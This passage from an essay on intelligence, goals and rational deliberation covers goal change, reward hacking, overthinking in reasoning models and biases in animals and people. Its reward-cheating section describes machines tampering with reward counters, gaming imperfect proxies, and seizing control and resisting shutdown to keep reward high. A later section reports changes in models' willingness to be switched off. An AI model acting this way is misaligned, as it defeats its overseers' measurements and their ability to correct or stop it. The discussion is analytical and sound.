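Totschnig predicts that a machine with general intelligence may well come to change its final goal. Totschnig thinks a machine could be autonomous in the philosophical sense, which means deciding for itself which goals or principles to follow. Engineers use the word differently when they call a self-driving car autonomous, since other people decide what the car is for.

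He admits that two familiar arguments for this are inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes change their ultimate goals, as when an activist leaves politics to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that evolution left people with a jumble of impulses, so the activist never had a single final goal. The second is that never reconsidering a goal seems stupid. Defenders reply that this may be a human prejudice, and that a machine might regard its stubbornness as consistency.

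Totschnig considers his own argument incontrovertible:

1. A machine with general intelligence would understand what goals are, as well as how to achieve them.
2. It would know that a goal has no authority unless some value or principle supports it.
3. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid in the light of the values it recognised.

In an earlier paper, he argued that we should expect this to change the machine's original goal, whichever of the four main theories of where values come from is right. These theories place the source of the machine's values in the objective world, its own reason, its evolution or its own will. He therefore predicts that its ends will change, but doesn't claim that they will be better by human standards. He thinks we needn't fear a paperclip maximiser, but also that we can't hope for a superhuman machine that stays under our control.

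The second premise is hard to reconcile with a final end. If a further value has to support the making of cubes, that value is the final end, and we can ask what supports it. The justification has to stop somewhere, and for the machine it could stop at cubes. Just as the machine could pass an ethics exam without caring about goodness, it could understand why goals need justification without wanting to justify its own. Totschnig's conclusion follows more easily for a machine that already cares whether its goals are justified. Such a machine seems possible, but whether a machine has this concern may depend on its design. Häggström thinks that how often an AI would reflect on its final goals may also depend on its design.

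Häggström also suggests that people's readiness to change their goals reflects confusion rather than greater intelligence. Because they lack a clear view of what they ultimately want, they try out different lives until one suits them, and other people can easily influence them. He thinks one of the best human approximations to a machine with complete clarity about its goal is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because many addicts wish they didn't want the drug, whereas the machine has no second desire that conflicts with its first.

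These pictures are hard to decide between because human intelligence is the only general intelligence we know well. In a research ethics blog post about Totschnig's article, Segerdahl (2022) gives his impression that the participants assume they should project some human self-image onto future AI, and argue only about which one is right. Totschnig starts from human general intelligence, while his opponents start from today's machines. Segerdahl asks whether it makes sense to look for the right image at all.

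### Learning that the goal makes no sense

An agent might also lose its goal without judging it, by discovering that what it wants doesn't exist. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis, an ontology being a theory of what exists. Suppose eighteenth-century chemists had built a machine to collect phlogiston, the substance they thought burning things gave off. Once the machine learned modern chemistry, it would know that there was none. It could conclude that its goal was impossible, or ask what the chemists would have wanted if they had known about oxygen. Totschnig, who also mentions phlogiston, compares this choice to the long dispute over how to interpret a political constitution.

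Even the goal of making titanium cubes is ambiguous. A solid cube one centimetre wide contains a thousand cubes one millimetre wide, and the machine has to decide whether to count them. Totschnig argues that technical language can't remove every ambiguity, because technical terms depend on scientific theories. Physicists define a metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so specifying a cube's width in metres relies on current theories of light and time.

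This is a more serious problem for goal preservation than reflection is. The machine can't work out which interpretation of its goal would lead to more cubes until it has decided what counts as a cube. Sometimes the old concept has an obvious replacement, which is why jewellers didn't have to change their trade when physicists found out what gold atoms are made of. If there are several candidates, the machine may have to pick one arbitrarily, and if there are none, it no longer has a goal. A goal can also stop guiding an agent even though its terms still make sense. A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem*, a post about machines that cheat, suggests that a paperclip maximiser might conclude that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips, and stop making them.

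In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor uses changes of ontology to argue that intelligence affects an agent's goals without fully determining them. She rejects both Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis and what she calls the Diagonality Thesis, that final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Both views assume that we can separate an agent's goals from its beliefs, but Taylor thinks the two aren't neatly separable in real agents.

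Häggström, drawing on a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the agent learns. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. There might instead be a limited number of places where it could settle, or none, in which case it would never stop changing.

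Taylor's main worry about changes of ontology is how an agent would translate its goal from an old theory to a new one. The agent could carry its goal over unchanged if the new theory only added detail, but relativity also contradicts Newton's physics, so translating a goal from one to the other has to distort something. Taylor doubts that there is a neutral way to measure which distortion is smallest, and after looking at the problem for a while she isn't convinced that it has a satisfactory solution. A commenter replied that this is very weak evidence that nobody can solve it.

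She also points out that animals that can't do mathematics don't value mathematical beauty. But Bostrom and Armstrong already allow that some goals are too complex for simple minds. The cube machine raises the opposite question of whether a brilliant mind could still want something simple. Taylor suspects that the concept of a paperclip is most relevant at around the human level of intelligence and becomes less natural above it. That would make a superintelligent paperclip maximiser odd but not impossible.

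Taylor also argues that an agent's choices don't show which beliefs and goals produced them. Suppose the composer thinks rain and sunshine equally likely. She values walking to her chess club at 2 in the rain and 10 in the sun, and staying at home at 5 in either case. The walk has an expected utility of 6, so she goes. Another woman thinks rain is twice as likely as sunshine, but values everything that happens in the rain half as much. For her, the walk has an expected utility of 4 and staying at home about 3.3, so she goes too, and the two women will agree about every similar choice. Taylor infers that if intelligence changes beliefs, it probably changes goals as well. This is one of her weaker arguments, as she acknowledges. The women would still give different answers if asked how likely rain was, so their choices aren't the only evidence of what they believe and want.

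Taylor puts more weight on the claim that agents come closer to maximising expected utility as they become more intelligent, which would make the form of their goals depend on their intelligence. She bases this on money pumps, which probably exert less pressure than she supposes, but even moderate pressure would mean that goals and intelligence aren't completely independent. She also observes that people who have thought more about ethics are more likely to accept certain unintuitive principles, and takes this as a sign that intelligent agents notice symmetries between the things they value. But people who already find such principles attractive may be more likely to study ethics, which could explain the correlation.

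If Taylor is right, an agent's ends will change as it learns, and the changes will partly reflect how intelligent it is. She denies that this makes superintelligent machines morally good, and she accepts that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible. One commenter argued that the weak form of the orthogonality thesis survives her objections. Her view is more of a challenge to those who expect an agent to keep exactly the goal it started with.

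### Cheating the reward signal

The most sceptical prediction began as a joke by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who tweeted that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, presumably after the idle hero of *The Big Lebowski*. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* presents it as a reply to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser.

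The joke depends on how developers train many AI systems. They set up a signal, the reward, that is high when the system does well, and the system learns to behave in ways that raise it. The serious version of the argument has three premises:

1. The machine wants as much reward as possible.
2. It is easier to fake the reward than to do the task.
3. A machine that could cover a planet with cube factories could also fake its reward.

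On this view, the machine would fake its reward and leave the planet alone. *The Lebowski Theorem* describes a machine meant to produce smiles, which it counts with cameras. It could show the cameras pictures of smiling faces or increase the count directly. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied the same possibility in 2011 by imagining agents with a "delusion box" that lets them change what they observe.

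Suppose the cube machine can spend a week either building a small factory or tampering with the counter that records its output. Whether a clever machine would cheat depends on whether it values the signal (the counter's reading) or what the signal is meant to track (the actual output).

| Plan | Cubes made | Counter reading |
|---|---|---|
| Build the factory | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tamper with the counter | 0 | 1,000,000 |

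A machine that values the reading will tamper with the counter, but one that values cubes will build the factory, even though it knows that tampering could raise the reading. The second machine judges both plans, and any proposal to change its goal, by the number of cubes it expects to result. Extra intelligence would make the first machine better at tampering and the second better at making cubes. Similarly, if the composer wants to write a masterpiece, she has no reason to take a pill that would make her believe she had written one. If she only wants to feel satisfied, the pill would save her a lot of work. A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* points out that many people pursue goals far harder than getting drugs.

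Bach's defenders can ask why the machine would care about cubes if its developers rewarded it for the reading. *The Lebowski Theorem* adds that alignment researchers seem inconsistent. They expect an AI to understand what winning at chess really means well enough to reject every way of cheating, but doubt that developers can get it to respect what avoiding a disaster really means. The post replies that developers have many chances to get the safeguards wrong, and one failure could be catastrophic. The machine might also understand both ideas and care about neither. Another commenter expects a trained machine to want something loosely correlated with its reward, and to fill the universe with chessboards piled with microscopic pieces.

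A machine can also fail at its objective without tampering with the signal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define reward hacking as optimising an imperfect substitute for the true objective and doing badly by the objective itself. For example, if the counter couldn't tell solid cubes from hollow ones, a machine meant to make solid cubes might save titanium by making only hollow ones, which the counter would accurately count as cubes.

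A superintelligent machine that values its reward has an end, which is to keep the signal high, though people sometimes take the Lebowski theorem to mean that it would have no ends and do nothing. It would have to stop people from switching it off. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes seizing control of the reward as "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". If such a machine took over the world and neutralised everyone who threatened it, it could give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its existence. It would no longer pursue cubes, but most people would find its new goal at least as pointless.

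## How long to think: the rational use of limited time

An agent with a settled goal still has to decide how long to think before acting on it. Thinking takes time, so the agent can't weigh every option. Suppose the chess composer has twelve half-formed ideas and wants to work on them in the best order. There are 479,001,600 possible orders, and considering one every second without stopping would take her about 15 years.

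The statistician Leonard Savage saw that the effort of thinking was a problem for expected utility theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he imagined someone betting on a remote digit of pi. The theory requires her to act on everything that follows from what she knows, so she would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. The economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing this ideal with behaviour suited to the information and computing power that real organisms have. One of his suggestions was satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough.

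### The value of thinking a little longer

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated thinking as an action with costs and benefits of its own. The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from thinking further, minus the cost of the time spent thinking. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, gives a one-step version of their approach:

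VOC(sₜ) = E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) | sₜ] − κ

Here sₜ is the agent's state of mind after t units of thought, and V(sₜ) is the utility it can expect if it stops and takes the option that now looks best. E[… | sₜ] is the average over what the next unit of thought might reveal, given what the agent knows so far, and κ is the utility lost by spending that unit. The agent should keep thinking while the result is positive.

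Thinking has no value if it couldn't change the decision, however interesting it is. Difficulty alone isn't a reason to continue either, because a hard problem may offer a promising next step or may leave the agent with nothing useful to try.

Looking only one step ahead can make an agent stop thinking too soon. Suppose the composer can finish problem A, worth 10 to her, or problem B, worth 14 if two separate lines of play both work and 6 otherwise. Each line has an even chance of working, so B is worth 8 on average. Checking a line takes time worth 0.3 to her. One check can raise B's expected value to 10 at most, which is no better than A, so the formula gives that check a negative value. But if she checks the second line whenever the first one works, she has a one-in-four chance of gaining 4, an expected gain of 1. The checks would take time worth 0.45 on average, leaving her a net gain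 of 0.55.

### When a more able agent should think more

Now suppose A is worth 10, while B is worth 16 with probability 0.2 and 7.25 otherwise. B is worth 9 on average, so the composer would choose A if she had to decide immediately. An hour of analysis would reveal B's true value. If it is 16, she will switch to B and gain 6; otherwise she will still choose A. The analysis therefore has an expected gain of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.

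Whether she should do it depends on what else she could do with the hour.

| Composer | Value of an hour | Time needed | Cost of finding out | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 60 minutes | 1 | +0.2 |
| More productive | 3 | 60 minutes | 3 | −1.8 |
| More productive, and thinks three times as fast | 3 | 20 minutes | 1 | +0.2 |

The ordinary composer should investigate. The more productive one should start on A, although a friend might call her careless. If she also thinks three times as fast, she should investigate too. In general, the value an agent gives up by analyzing is proportional to the value of an hour divided by the speed of thought, so the effect of ability depends on whether thinking and acting speed up together. An agent should deliberate less if it becomes better at acting but no faster at thinking, and more if only its thinking speeds up.

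The example keeps the values of A and B fixed. If greater talent tripled those as well, the analysis would gain 3.6, and even a slow thinker whose hour was worth 3 should do it. If the analysis is right only 80 per cent of the time, the composer will miss some good opportunities and sometimes choose B when it is worth 7.25, which reduces the expected gain to 0.52. The ordinary composer should then skip the analysis. An agent with reliable judgement can therefore have good reason to think about a question that a less reliable agent should leave alone.

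### Deciding how long to decide

The composer also needs time to work out whether the analysis is worth an hour. The analysis leaves the ordinary composer only 0.2 better off, and her hour is worth 1, so spending 12 minutes deciding whether to do it would use up that benefit. She could ask whether those minutes were worth spending, and then whether that question was worth asking. If she had to justify every stage of deliberation by deliberating about it, she would never start work. Savage suspected that including the time and effort of thinking in decision theory would lead to a paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

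In practice, an agent can escape the regress by following a rule without justifying it. The composer might drop any problem that hasn't worked after three hours. The rule takes almost no thought to apply, though it will occasionally make her abandon a good problem just before she would have solved it.

Bounded optimality, which Russell developed with Devika Subramanian, is a way to judge such rules. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program that does best on average in its environment, out of all the programs its hardware could run. This standard applies to the whole program, including the part that decides when to stop thinking. A bounded-optimal agent can therefore make mistakes that more thought would have prevented, because a program that avoided them would do worse elsewhere. The standard also takes the agent's goal as given, so the cube machine could meet it.

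This explains what it would mean to stop thinking at the right time, but finding the best program may be far harder than any decision the program will be used to make. Evolution, training or a designer may have done that work in advance. An agent that has to find its own program can only improve the rules it has, and at some point further search will take more time than the improvement is worth.

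Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths applied a similar standard to people in resource-rational analysis, which treats thinking as the best use of limited computing resources. A researcher specifies the task, the available mental strategies and the time and effort each one takes, then works out which strategy is best and compares it with what people do. By this standard, some apparent errors are sensible shortcuts. But a researcher who can freely choose the estimates of time and effort could make almost any behaviour look optimal, much as some utility function fits any series of choices. The explanation is more convincing if the same estimates also predict behaviour on a new task.

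### Why idle-looking exploration can pay

The formula applies to trying things out as well as to thinking about them. Suppose the composer's usual problems are worth 10 a month to her, and she has never composed helpmates, in which both sides cooperate to checkmate Black. She has a one-in-four chance of being brilliant at them and producing work worth 14 a month; otherwise, her helpmates would be worth 6 a month. Their expected value is therefore 8 a month, so she should ignore them if she has only one month left to compose.

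If she has twelve months, she should try them. She loses 2 on average in the trial month, but has a one-in-four chance of gaining 4 a month for the remaining eleven months, an expected gain of 11. The trial therefore has an expected net value of 9, even though three times in four it produces only a poor month's work. A friend who saw only the poor month might reasonably but wrongly conclude that she had wasted it.

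Play can be worthwhile for the same reason. A child who spends an afternoon damming a stream doesn't know which of the things she learns will be useful, but she has decades to use them, and failure does little harm. Such activities have positive expected value when the agent has enough time left to benefit, some possible result would change what it does later, and the expected benefit outweighs the time spent and the possible harm. They can also be worth doing simply because the agent enjoys them.

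More able agents don't always have more reason to explore. They may find more uses for a discovery, but they may also be able to predict the result without exploring. They can also explore more freely in thought than in action, since imagining a terrible chess move takes only time, while playing it can lose the game.

This defends the composer's ten years less well than it may seem to. During the first year she was learning whether she liked composing and was good at it. By the tenth she presumably knew, so she has to justify most of the decade by what the problems were worth to her. The cube machine would be harder to judge. If it spent a century testing strange alloys, we might not be able to tell whether it was exploring sensibly or wasting its time.

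### When reasoning models think too long

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This lets researchers measure their thinking in tokens, the words and word fragments a model produces one at a time. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four models answer each question 20 times and compared the answers by the length of their reasoning. The questions came from three mathematics competitions and a set of difficult science questions. The table gives average accuracy on the mathematics questions.

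| Model | Shortest reasoning | Random choice | Longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on hard questions as on easy ones, and hard questions do seem to need more thought, so these results don't mean that the models should think less about everything. The results also don't prove that long reasoning causes mistakes, since a model that has gone wrong may keep writing because it is stuck. The training experiment by Hassid and colleagues is better evidence that it does, but the effect was small. A model trained on the shortest of several solutions scored 57.9 per cent in mathematics, against 56.3 per cent for one trained on randomly chosen solutions, and used 5.8 per cent fewer tokens.

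Another way to test for overthinking is to interrupt a single line of reasoning at different points. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, did this with six models, which answered 16 times from each stopping point. On average, 64.3 per cent of the reasoning came after accuracy first peaked, and final accuracy was 9.03 percentage points below the peak. The drop was only 1.83 points on a general set of mathematics problems, where most of the extra reasoning was wasteful rather than harmful, but 16.98 points on graduate-level science questions.

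The 9-point loss probably exaggerates what a model could recover. Guan and colleagues identified each peak afterwards from a limited number of answers, and the highest of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck. A model also has to stop or continue without information about how the rest of its reasoning will turn out, so continuing can be the right decision even when it leads to a worse answer.

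Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer reasoning would lower accuracy. In one, a prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probability puzzles, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90 per cent as its reasoning grew longer. It fell to about 80 per cent when the distraction was fragments of code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent with five distracting puzzles, though only when it chose its own reasoning length. Claude Opus 4's accuracy also fell when the researchers set its thinking budget, so its drop is less likely to be due only to the model writing more when stuck.

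Gema and colleagues found that, when predicting students' grades, Claude Opus 4 at first relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades less well. Giving it a few examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this. The preferences that models expressed also changed with longer reasoning. The share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72 to 76 per cent for OpenAI's o3.

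The effect isn't universal. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests, and o3 did better on the code version of the fruit task with a larger budget. The researchers chose tasks likely to cause trouble and tested models from 2025, so their results are good evidence that longer thought can reduce accuracy, but don't establish how often it does so in current models.

In the classical theory, thinking longer uses up time but can't otherwise make a decision worse on average, because the agent can ignore the result. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that this assumption fails for agents built on language models. This is probably because a model generates its answer from everything it has already written, including its bad ideas. Longer reasoning may also make the model's errors less consistent from one attempt to the next.

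Wang compared how people and models persist with difficult problems. On a set of 400 visual puzzles, models tended to write more on puzzles that took people longer, but the correlation was weak. When comparing attempts at the same puzzle, Wang found that people spent about a quarter longer on successful attempts than on failed ones. Models did the reverse, writing about a quarter more when they failed. People may have given up when they saw no way forward, but the data can't establish this. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the models' result partly reflects differences between them. The pattern was less clear on a test of relational reasoning.

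A model can spend too long on a question by giving up on ideas too early as well as too late. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites research in which wrong answers contained 225 per cent more tokens than correct ones and 418 per cent more switches between ideas. It also cites a finding that the best length of reasoning gets shorter as models become more capable. If this holds generally, a stronger model that thinks as long as a weaker one about the same question is probably wasting time.

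### Dividing thought between tasks

Using time well requires dividing it among questions as well as knowing when to stop on each one. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models mathematics exams with 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each model could see how many points every question was worth and had a single budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam.

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared. On the 20-question exams, later questions got much less effort (the correlation between position and effort was −0.48), and effort was only weakly correlated with points (0.11). The five smaller models did substantial work on 80 per cent of the questions in short exams but only 40 per cent in the longest. In one set of 10-question exams, about a third of all reasoning went to questions that the same model had failed to solve even with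 a large separate budget.

The two DeepSeek-V4 models were the strongest in the group, but they divided their thinking among questions no better than the others. When easy questions carried the most points, putting the hard questions first lowered their scores by 16 to 19 points. All seven models would have done better on the 20-question exams by dividing the budget equally and answering each question separately, although separate prompts also remove any interference between questions. Telling the smaller models to plan helped them reach more questions, but the points still had little effect on how they used the budget.

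In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, a model could change its approach during the exam. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) instead asked 20 models to commit to a plan before starting, choosing which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to spend on each. Reasoning longer before planning helped only some models. Plans scored much worse when a problem counted as solved only if the model had set aside enough tokens for it. Models made these budgeting mistakes even when they had solved all the problems before.

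Training may improve these decisions. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, taught models to predict how much reasoning a problem would take and to skip problems that weren't worth it. In mathematics, scores under tight budgets were as much as 417 per cent higher than those of the best alternative using the same underlying model, though such a large relative gain may partly reflect a low baseline. *When2Think* (2026) describes a model that decides whether to reason before answering. It reasoned first on about 20 per cent of the easiest problems in a standard mathematics test and over 70 per cent of the hardest. This is a sensible response to difficulty, but the test didn't require the model to consider other uses for the tokens.

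Other researchers put a separate process in charge of the reasoning. *MetaCtrl* (2026) treats overthinking as a failure to keep weighing the expected benefit of further reasoning against the resources it would use, and adds a controller to do this as the work proceeds. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that first reasons about which work is worth doing. With three frontier models on four benchmarks, it outperformed agents without this step in every matched comparison at the main budgets. It also used more of its budget than they did, so doing more work may explain some of its advantage.

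## Intelligence and rational choice in animals and people

If greater ability made choices more consistent, people should break the axioms of rational choice less often than chimpanzees or pigeons do. Some experiments seem to show the opposite. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a prize, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A player who only wants as much of the prize as possible should accept any offer above zero. Jensen, Call and Tomasello devised a version for chimpanzees in 2007. Zilhão recounts in *Cognition and Rationality* that the chimpanzees almost always accepted whatever they were offered, whereas people often turn down low offers as unfair.

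The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in 2013 that such results are less paradoxical than they sound. In his view, people break the axioms because their minds are more complex, not because they lack computing power. He gives three reasons why it is easier for a simpler mind to be consistent.

### Context, symbols and second thoughts

One reason is contextual complexity. People respond to the situation an option comes up in as well as to the option itself. Suppose the chess composer would rather spend Sunday composing a chess problem than writing to her aunt. On a Sunday when she could also visit the aunt in hospital, she writes the letter, because composing would now feel like a snub. The option of visiting has reversed her ranking of the other two, although she doesn't choose it. This breaks a common rule called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. She could reply that composing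 when she might be at the hospital is a different option from composing on an ordinary Sunday. But the more details she uses to distinguish options, the more options she has to rank, and the harder it is to rank them consistently.

People also choose things for what they stand for, which Stanovich calls symbolic complexity. The composer might refuse to swap her late teacher's chess set for a better one, although she would swap any other old set. A utility function can include what the set means to her, as long as that meaning stays the same. But symbolic meanings often change. She may go to her club every Thursday because missing a meeting would mean she had stopped taking chess seriously, then stay away for a month after publishing a problem.

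The third reason is that people judge their own desires. Stanovich describes a smoker, John, who prefers smoking but wishes he preferred not to smoke. John can also ask whether he approves of that wish. If he does, he feels more pressure to change, and he may see his doctor or avoid smoky bars. Stanovich thinks three levels of preference are probably the most that people can manage outside social matters. While John is trying to change, he might buy cigarettes on Monday and throw them away on Tuesday. A contented smoker's choices would look more consistent, but perhaps only because he has never asked whether he wants to be a smoker.

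If this is right, an ability can make an agent less coherent while improving it in another way. Nabokov could regret his chess problems only because he could compare what he had done with what he thought worth doing. Stanovich even suggests that people who rely on quick intuition might do better than people who also deliberate, if consistency is the only standard.

The ultimatum game is weak evidence for this view, though, because rejecting an unfair offer breaks none of the axioms. A player who cares about fairness can refuse every offer below 30 per cent of the prize and still be perfectly consistent. Knoch and colleagues found in 2006 that people accepted more low offers when magnetic pulses disrupted a region of the right prefrontal cortex, and Stanovich thinks people use this region to pursue fairness. If so, the pulses weakened one of the players' ends rather than correcting a mistake.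 The chimpanzees may simply have cared less about fairness.

### Three properties under one name

Zilhão thinks the comparison between species is also ambiguous, because "rationality" can mean three different things. He takes this distinction from a 2006 work by Kacelnik, who studies animal behaviour. Psychological rationality means having a connected set of beliefs and desires, and perhaps reasoning from them. Economic rationality means choosing consistently, as though maximising expected utility. Biological rationality means maximising fitness, which is the success of an organism's genes relative to other genes in the population.

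Economic rationality is close to what decision theorists call coherence. Biological rationality uses a standard from outside the agent, because an animal can spread its genes without wanting to. If the composer has no children because she spends every evening at her chessboard, she does badly by the biological standard, though she may be doing exactly what she wants.

Zilhão uses these terms to restate Stanovich's argument:

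1. Biological rationality is common throughout nature.
2. Animals live in simple worlds and have simple minds, and they easily achieve economic rationality.
3. Humans live in complex worlds and have complex minds, and they find economic rationality very hard.
4. So psychological complexity breaks a connection between biological and economic rationality that holds elsewhere in nature.

Zilhão rejects the idea that biological rationality normally brings economic rationality. Kacelnik pointed out that an animal that consistently maximises fitness is consistently maximising something, but its choices between foods may still look inconsistent. Suppose a bird prefers seeds to a worm when it is hungry, because it can eat them faster, and prefers the worm when it is well fed. Each choice may be best for its survival, but a researcher who ignores hunger will record a reversal. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio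 and Kacelnik argued in 2004 that such changes in an animal's state cause some apparent violations of rationality.

The researcher could make the bird consistent by treating "seeds when hungry" and "seeds when full" as separate options. The composer defended her Sunday letter in the same way. But Shah's objection to coherence arguments applies here too, since we learn little from a description flexible enough to fit any choices. Tests of biological rationality have a similar weakness. Researchers can observe which strategy an animal prefers, but with the right assumptions they could count nearly any strategy as the one that maximises fitness.

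Zilhão concludes that birds, rats and chimpanzees are no better than humans at rational agency. His evidence supports only the weaker claim that animals also make choices that look inconsistent. To find out which species does so more often, researchers would have to give several species the same task, with options that mean the same thing to each.

### Sunk costs

Psychologists have come closest to such a comparison in studying sunk costs, meaning time, effort or money that someone has spent and can't recover. Suppose the composer has put three months into a problem she probably won't solve, and has a better idea for another one. If she continues with the old problem only because stopping would waste the three months, she is dividing her time badly. This mistake is also called the Concorde fallacy, after the supersonic airliner that the British and French governments kept paying for.

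Arkes and Ayton reviewed the evidence in 1999 and found no clear case of the sunk cost fallacy in animals. In the apparent cases, they argued, the animal could have been responding to future benefits. For example, a bird that defends a large brood more fiercely than a small one may seem to be protecting its past investment, but it also has more offspring to gain. They suggested that people commit the fallacy because they learn the rule "don't waste" and apply it where there is nothing left to save. Animals form fewer general rules, so they respond more directly to the rewards in front of them. This fits Stanovich's view, since forming general rules is part of being intelligent.

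*Why humans care about sunk costs while animals don't* accepts the contrast and looks for an evolutionary reason. In its model, sticking with a bad decision lowers an individual's payoff and slows population growth in the long run, but it speeds up adaptation because the loss works as a kind of self-punishment.

More recent experiments cast doubt on the contrast itself. According to *Sunk cost fallacy*, an entry in a behavioural economics reference guide, Sweis and colleagues found in 2018 that rats, mice and humans were all sensitive to sunk costs once they had decided to pursue a reward. Kanazawa (2021), in *Economics and Epicycles*, also cites reports of the fallacy in ants, locusts, fish, pigeons and starlings.

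Some findings that animals honour sunk costs could be illusions. Suppose a rat waiting for food is eager on half its attempts and lukewarm on the rest. In any ten seconds of waiting, it has a 90 per cent chance of staying if it is eager and a 50 per cent chance if it is lukewarm, regardless of how long it has already waited. At the start, its average chance of staying for the next ten seconds is 70 per cent. After ten seconds, it has abandoned half the lukewarm attempts but only a tenth of the eager ones, so 64 per cent of those that remain are eager. Its average chance of staying for another ten seconds is now 76 per cent. The rat seems to value the time it has already spent waiting, although it doesn't. Researchers have to rule out this explanation before they can conclude that an animal honours sunk costs.

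### Biases as adaptations

If ants and people do make the same mistake, human complexity can't be its only cause. Kanazawa argues that natural selection is the common cause, and that economists have been using the wrong standard of rationality. Cosmides and Tooby (2021) raise the same issue in *Adaptationism*, noting that psychologists first took their standards from logic, statistics and economics, and asking which standards suit an animal whose mind natural selection designed.

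Kanazawa explains the sunk-cost fallacy by pointing out that our ancestors had no price tags. Someone choosing between one gazelle and seven hedgehogs could roughly judge the value of each option by the time and effort the catch took. If effort indicates value, it makes sense to keep pursuing something that has already taken a lot of effort.

Kanazawa gives a similar explanation of mental accounting, the habit of keeping money for different purposes separate. People who have just spent $50 on a basketball game are less willing to buy a theatre ticket than people who have just paid a $50 parking fine. He says that resources in the ancestral environment weren't interchangeable. A favour one friend owed you couldn't help you kill a large animal or repay another friend.

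These explanations are plausible, but once we know that people have a habit, we can easily think of an ancestral benefit for it. Kanazawa also cites simulations by Hintze and colleagues in which caution about risk evolved only in groups of fewer than about 150. These are better support, because they could have come out differently. But he concedes that many biases probably originated long before human groups of that size, since ants and locusts share them. He also concedes that he would need a more complex account of sunk costs if Arkes and Ayton were right about animals.

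A habit that helped our ancestors can still be a poor means to what someone wants now. If the composer spends another three months on a hopeless problem, she does so while clearly seeing that the other idea is better, and her situation is different from that of an ancestor choosing between gazelles and hedgehogs. Kanazawa's theory may explain why she finds it hard to stop, but it doesn't give her a reason to continue.

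### Whether abler people avoid biases

Comparisons between people avoid some of these difficulties, because everyone can read the same question. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which cognitive ability was unrelated to many well-known biases, including the sunk-cost effect, framing (choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently) and anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate). People also gave extra weight to guaranteed outcomes, as in Allais's puzzle, regardless of ability.

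In a further experiment, more able people did avoid some mistakes more often. One was denominator neglect, as when someone prefers nine winning tickets in a hundred to one in ten because nine is more than one. Another was probability matching. Suppose a light is red 70 per cent of the time and green otherwise, at random. Someone who always guesses red will be right 70 per cent of the time, but someone who guesses red on only 70 per cent of the trials will be right 58 per cent of the time. Both mistakes are poor choices of means that a simple calculation would reveal.

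The design of the studies partly explains this pattern. Stanovich's article for the British Psychological Society, *What intelligence tests miss*, points out that many classic biases are independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a question. For example, researchers could tell one group that 80 per cent of students pass a course and another that 20 per cent fail, and then ask who would enrol. If the wording affects abler participants as much as others, the framing effect is unrelated to ability. But no participant has answered both versions, so nobody has given inconsistent answers. Someone who saw both could notice that they mean the same thing, and ability might help with that. Ability may therefore help people solve a problem they have noticed without making them much more likely to notice it unprompted.

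The participants were also students, who differ less in ability than the general population does. *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations*, which lukeprog posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes a caveat that the samples came mostly from the upper half of people who take the SAT, the American college admissions test. If the correlation between ability and avoiding a bias were 0.3 in the whole population, and students varied only half as much in ability, it would be about 0.16 among the students, which a small study could easily miss. A comment on the table mentions a study of 21 gifted and 82 poor children that found no difference between the groups on a sunk-cost question. Those groups presumably differed more in ability than students do, but 21 gifted children are too few to rule out a modest difference.

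Newer evidence suggests that sunk-cost behaviour has some relation to ability. In 2021, Ronayne and colleagues found that cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an answer that comes to mind too easily, was a highly significant predictor of it. One of the three questions in the usual test of cognitive reflection is how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is five cents, though ten seems right. People who are good at arithmetic can still say ten because they don't stop to check, so the test measures a habit as well as an ability.

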